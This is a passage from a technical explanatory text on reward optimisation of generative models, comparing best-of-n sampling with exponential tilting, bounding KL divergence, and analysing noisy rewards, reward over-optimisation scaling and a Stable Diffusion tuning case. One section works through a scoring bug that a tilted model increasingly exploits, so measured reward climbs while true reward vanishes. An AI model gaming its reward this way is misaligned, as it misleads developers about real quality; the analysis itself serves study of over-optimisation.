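Small steps change this relation. With the best control variate and exact sampling in each round, the earlier calculation gave a total of λ²σ² samples. This is the square of the gain measured in standard deviations, so doubling the gain takes only four times as many samples.

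### Picking the best of n

A developer can also leave the model alone, draw n samples for each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. If no two samples have the same reward, the probability of x under this best-of-n rule is n F(r(x))^{n−1} times its base probability, where F(r) is the fraction of base samples with reward at most r. For a continuous reward distribution, the KL divergence from the base model is

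$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This expression is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and gets its output as its reward. For n = 10 the expression gives 1.40 nats, but the true divergence is 0.69 nats and cannot exceed log 2 for any n. A plot that used the expression here would make best-of-n look much less efficient than it is. When rewards are distinct and no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 100 and δ of one in a million, that is 0.02 nats.

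For normal rewards, best-of-n is nearly as good as the optimal tilt with the same KL divergence. Gains are again in standard deviations.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain, best of n | Gain, exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

Best-of-n makes a sample at most n times as likely as it is under the base model, so it resembles a tilt with capped weights. Its second-moment ratio is n²/(2n − 1), or about 50 for n = 100. An exponential tilt with the same gain in reward has a ratio of about 540.

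The two distributions are identical if F(r)^{n−1} is proportional to e^{λr}. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that, for distinct rewards, this happens only when the rewards have a maximum b and

$$F(r) = e^{\lambda(r-b)/(n-1)} \quad \text{for } r \le b.$$

Such rewards fall off exponentially below the maximum. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also study long texts in which each token depends on a limited context and the reward is a sum of local scores. If n grows exponentially with the text's length, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilt goes to zero. Earlier work had shown this for independent tokens. The total divergence may still grow, so the theorem does not imply that the two methods produce the same texts.

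Pass-or-fail rewards are outside the first theorem because they have ties, but there the agreement is exact. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it leaves the proportions among successes and among failures unchanged, and only the success rate moves. With base success rate s, it is therefore a tilt with

$$e^{\lambda} = \frac{1-(1-s)^n}{(1-s)^n}\cdot\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

For s = 0.1, eight samples correspond to λ = 2.5 and 28 samples to λ = 5.1. The factor e^λ is close to n for very hard prompts and larger for easier ones, so a fixed n applies a different tilt to each prompt.

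The gain from a pass-or-fail reward levels off at 1 − s, where every answer is correct. At s = 0.1, raising λ from 5 to 10 adds less than 6 percentage points to the success rate. The KL divergence also levels off, at log(1/s), which is 2.3 nats for s = 0.1.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n with trained models on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and responding safely to harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter one. They estimated the highest possible reward at each KL divergence by reweighting 10,000 base samples per prompt. Best-of-n came close to this limit throughout. Models trained with three common methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell well short of it at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search over settings.

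The result for best-of-n is believable at small divergences, where the normal calculation also puts it above 90 per cent of the limit. The comparison is less informative at large divergences, because the reward estimated from a reweighted batch of 10,000 can never exceed that of its best sample, and best-of-n with n near 10,000 returns about the same reward. The two curves would therefore meet there even if the true tilt had a much higher reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates converge slowly for strong tilts.

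Best-of-n also takes more computation to run than a tuned model, because it generates and scores n samples for each output instead of generating one. Soft best-of-n requires the same extra computation. Its KL divergence exceeds that of the full tilt by at most log 2, according to *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*.

### When the reward is partly wrong

So far the reward has been exactly what the developer wants. In practice it is usually an estimate, r + e, where r is the true reward and e is an error. Suppose first that e is a fixed property of each sample, independent of r and normal with variance τ². A tilt of strength λ then raises the measured reward by λ(σ² + τ²) but the true reward by only λσ². The real share of the measured gain is

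$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

The weights depend on the sum of the true reward and the error, so M(λ) = e^{λ²(σ² + τ²)}. If the error varies as much as the true reward (τ = σ), half the measured gain is in the true reward. At λσ = 2, adding this error raises M from 55 to about 3,000 and the KL divergence from 2 to 4 nats, without changing the true gain.

If the error e in an imperfect reward is independent of the true reward r, the loss of true reward at a given λ is exactly zero, however large the errors are. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe this loss as growing exponentially with the error and with λ, because their formula contains the factor e^{λe}, but that factor averages out when e is independent of r. Independent errors still waste samples and KL divergence.

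The true reward falls as λ rises only when it is negatively correlated with the measured reward under the current tilt. A rare scoring bug can cause this. Suppose true rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scoring program measures them correctly except for one base sample in 10,000, which has a true reward of 0 but gets a score of 8.

| λ | Share of outputs that exploit the bug | Mean measured reward | Mean true reward |
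|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 15% | 2.07 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 84% | 6.97 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 99% | 7.95 | 0.02 |

The measured reward keeps rising while nearly all the true gain disappears. A single batch of 1,000 base samples misses the bug nine times out of ten, so a developer who reweights once will usually see nothing wrong. A program that draws new samples over many rounds is much more likely to find it.

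Scoring noise is a separate problem. Some scores change each time the program computes them, for example when another language model acts as the judge. If the noise is normal with standard deviation τ(x), the average weight of a sample is

$$\mathbb{E}[w \mid x] = e^{\lambda r(x) + \lambda^2\tau(x)^2/2}.$$

When τ is the same for every sample, the extra factor cancels. When it varies, the tilt gives more weight to samples that are hard to score consistently. At λ = 3, an answer with τ = 1 gets 90 times the weight of an equally good answer with no noise. Averaging k independent scores divides the extra exponent by k. Splitting the tilt into m rounds of strength h = λ/m and scoring new samples in each has a similar effect, because each round adds h²τ(x)²/2 to the exponent, for a total of λ²τ(x)²/(2m). Ten rounds would reduce the factor of 90 to about 1.6.

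More rounds do not remove errors that a learned reward model makes every time. Averaging several reward models can help with these errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as more models are averaged, the true reward after tuning converges to the value it would have if the reward models were averaged over all possible training runs. The rate of convergence is one over the square root of the number of models. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share.

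### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the standard experiment in 2022. They used one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised against the imitations. As the KL divergence grew, the gold reward first rose roughly as the square root of the divergence and then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and varied the amount of training data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and the imitations have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the imitations on between 600 and 300,000 pairwise comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold reward that any setting reached, for best-of-n and for exponential tilting.

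The peak gain grew roughly linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. With error-free comparisons, this curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation, and the two optimisation methods gave nearly the same fits. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises by only 40 per cent.

Their theory explains the shape by treating comparisons much like samples. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If a fraction φ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, and true rewards are independent and normal, the gain is at most

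$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1+2\varphi M)\}}.$$

A developer should therefore let the KL divergence grow with log M and no faster. A larger KL budget cannot raise this limit. Doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power.

The theory matches the shape of the measured curve better than it matches the conditions of the experiment. It assumes that comparisons give no information about responses that were not compared, which would mean no gain on new responses to new prompts. All the measured gains come from generalisation, which φ represents only loosely. For the smallest imitation model, √(log M) and log M fit the data about equally well, explaining 99.2 and 99.0 per cent of the variation. The square root fits better for the larger models. Aouad and colleagues implement the tilt by reweighting the 8,192 responses, so the experiment can't show what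 happens when many rounds of training move a model beyond those responses.

### Which tilt did Stable Diffusion receive?

All these relations use the tilt a model actually has, which may differ from the λ in its training objective. An experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 illustrates the difference, in which Potaptchik and colleagues compared Tilt Matching with adjoint matching. The reward was ImageReward, a learned score of human preference, and the diversity measure was DreamSim.

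| Model | Nominal λ | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0 | 0.19 | 0.385 |
| Adjoint matching | 1 | 0.22 | 0.383 |
| Tilt Matching | 1 | 0.45 | 0.338 |
| Adjoint matching | 100 | 0.79 | 0.336 |

The methods in the second and third rows have the same nominal target, but their results differ by much more than the reported margins of error, which are about 0.07 for reward and 0.01 for diversity. At least one of the methods therefore missed the target.

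An independent result helps to identify which method missed the intended tilt. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) reports an ImageReward of 0.187 for single images from the same generator and 0.737 for the best of four. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation σ is about 0.53, and a tilt of λ = 1 should gain about σ², or 0.29. Tilt Matching gained 0.26 and adjoint matching 0.03. Dividing each gain by σ² gives an effective λ of about 0.9 for Tilt Matching, 0.1 for adjoint matching at a nominal 1, and 2.1 for adjoint matching at a nominal 100.

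This rough check assumes that rewards are normal with a similar spread for every prompt, and that both papers used the same prompts, as their matching scores for the untuned model suggest. But the conclusion about the last row hardly depends on these assumptions, because an exact tilt at λ = 100 would produce almost only the best images the base model can make, and the tuned model scored barely higher than the best of four.

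In theory, adjoint matching has the correct tilt as its optimum, so its shortfall probably comes from the training, for example from stopping too early. Potaptchik and colleagues see it as an advantage that their method, Tilt Matching, needs no reward multiplier, and it did come closer to its nominal target. However, adjoint matching at a nominal 100 reached a much higher reward with almost the same diversity, so a developer who cares about those two measures would prefer it. Tilt Matching may also have lost more diversity than a tilt of that size requires, and a match in mean reward cannot rule this out.

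Reweighting could have answered the question about the target directly. At λ = 1 and σ = 0.53, the effective sample size (ESS) is about 75 per cent of the batch, so a hundred untuned images for each of a hundred prompts would give the correct tilted mean for those prompts to within about 0.01.
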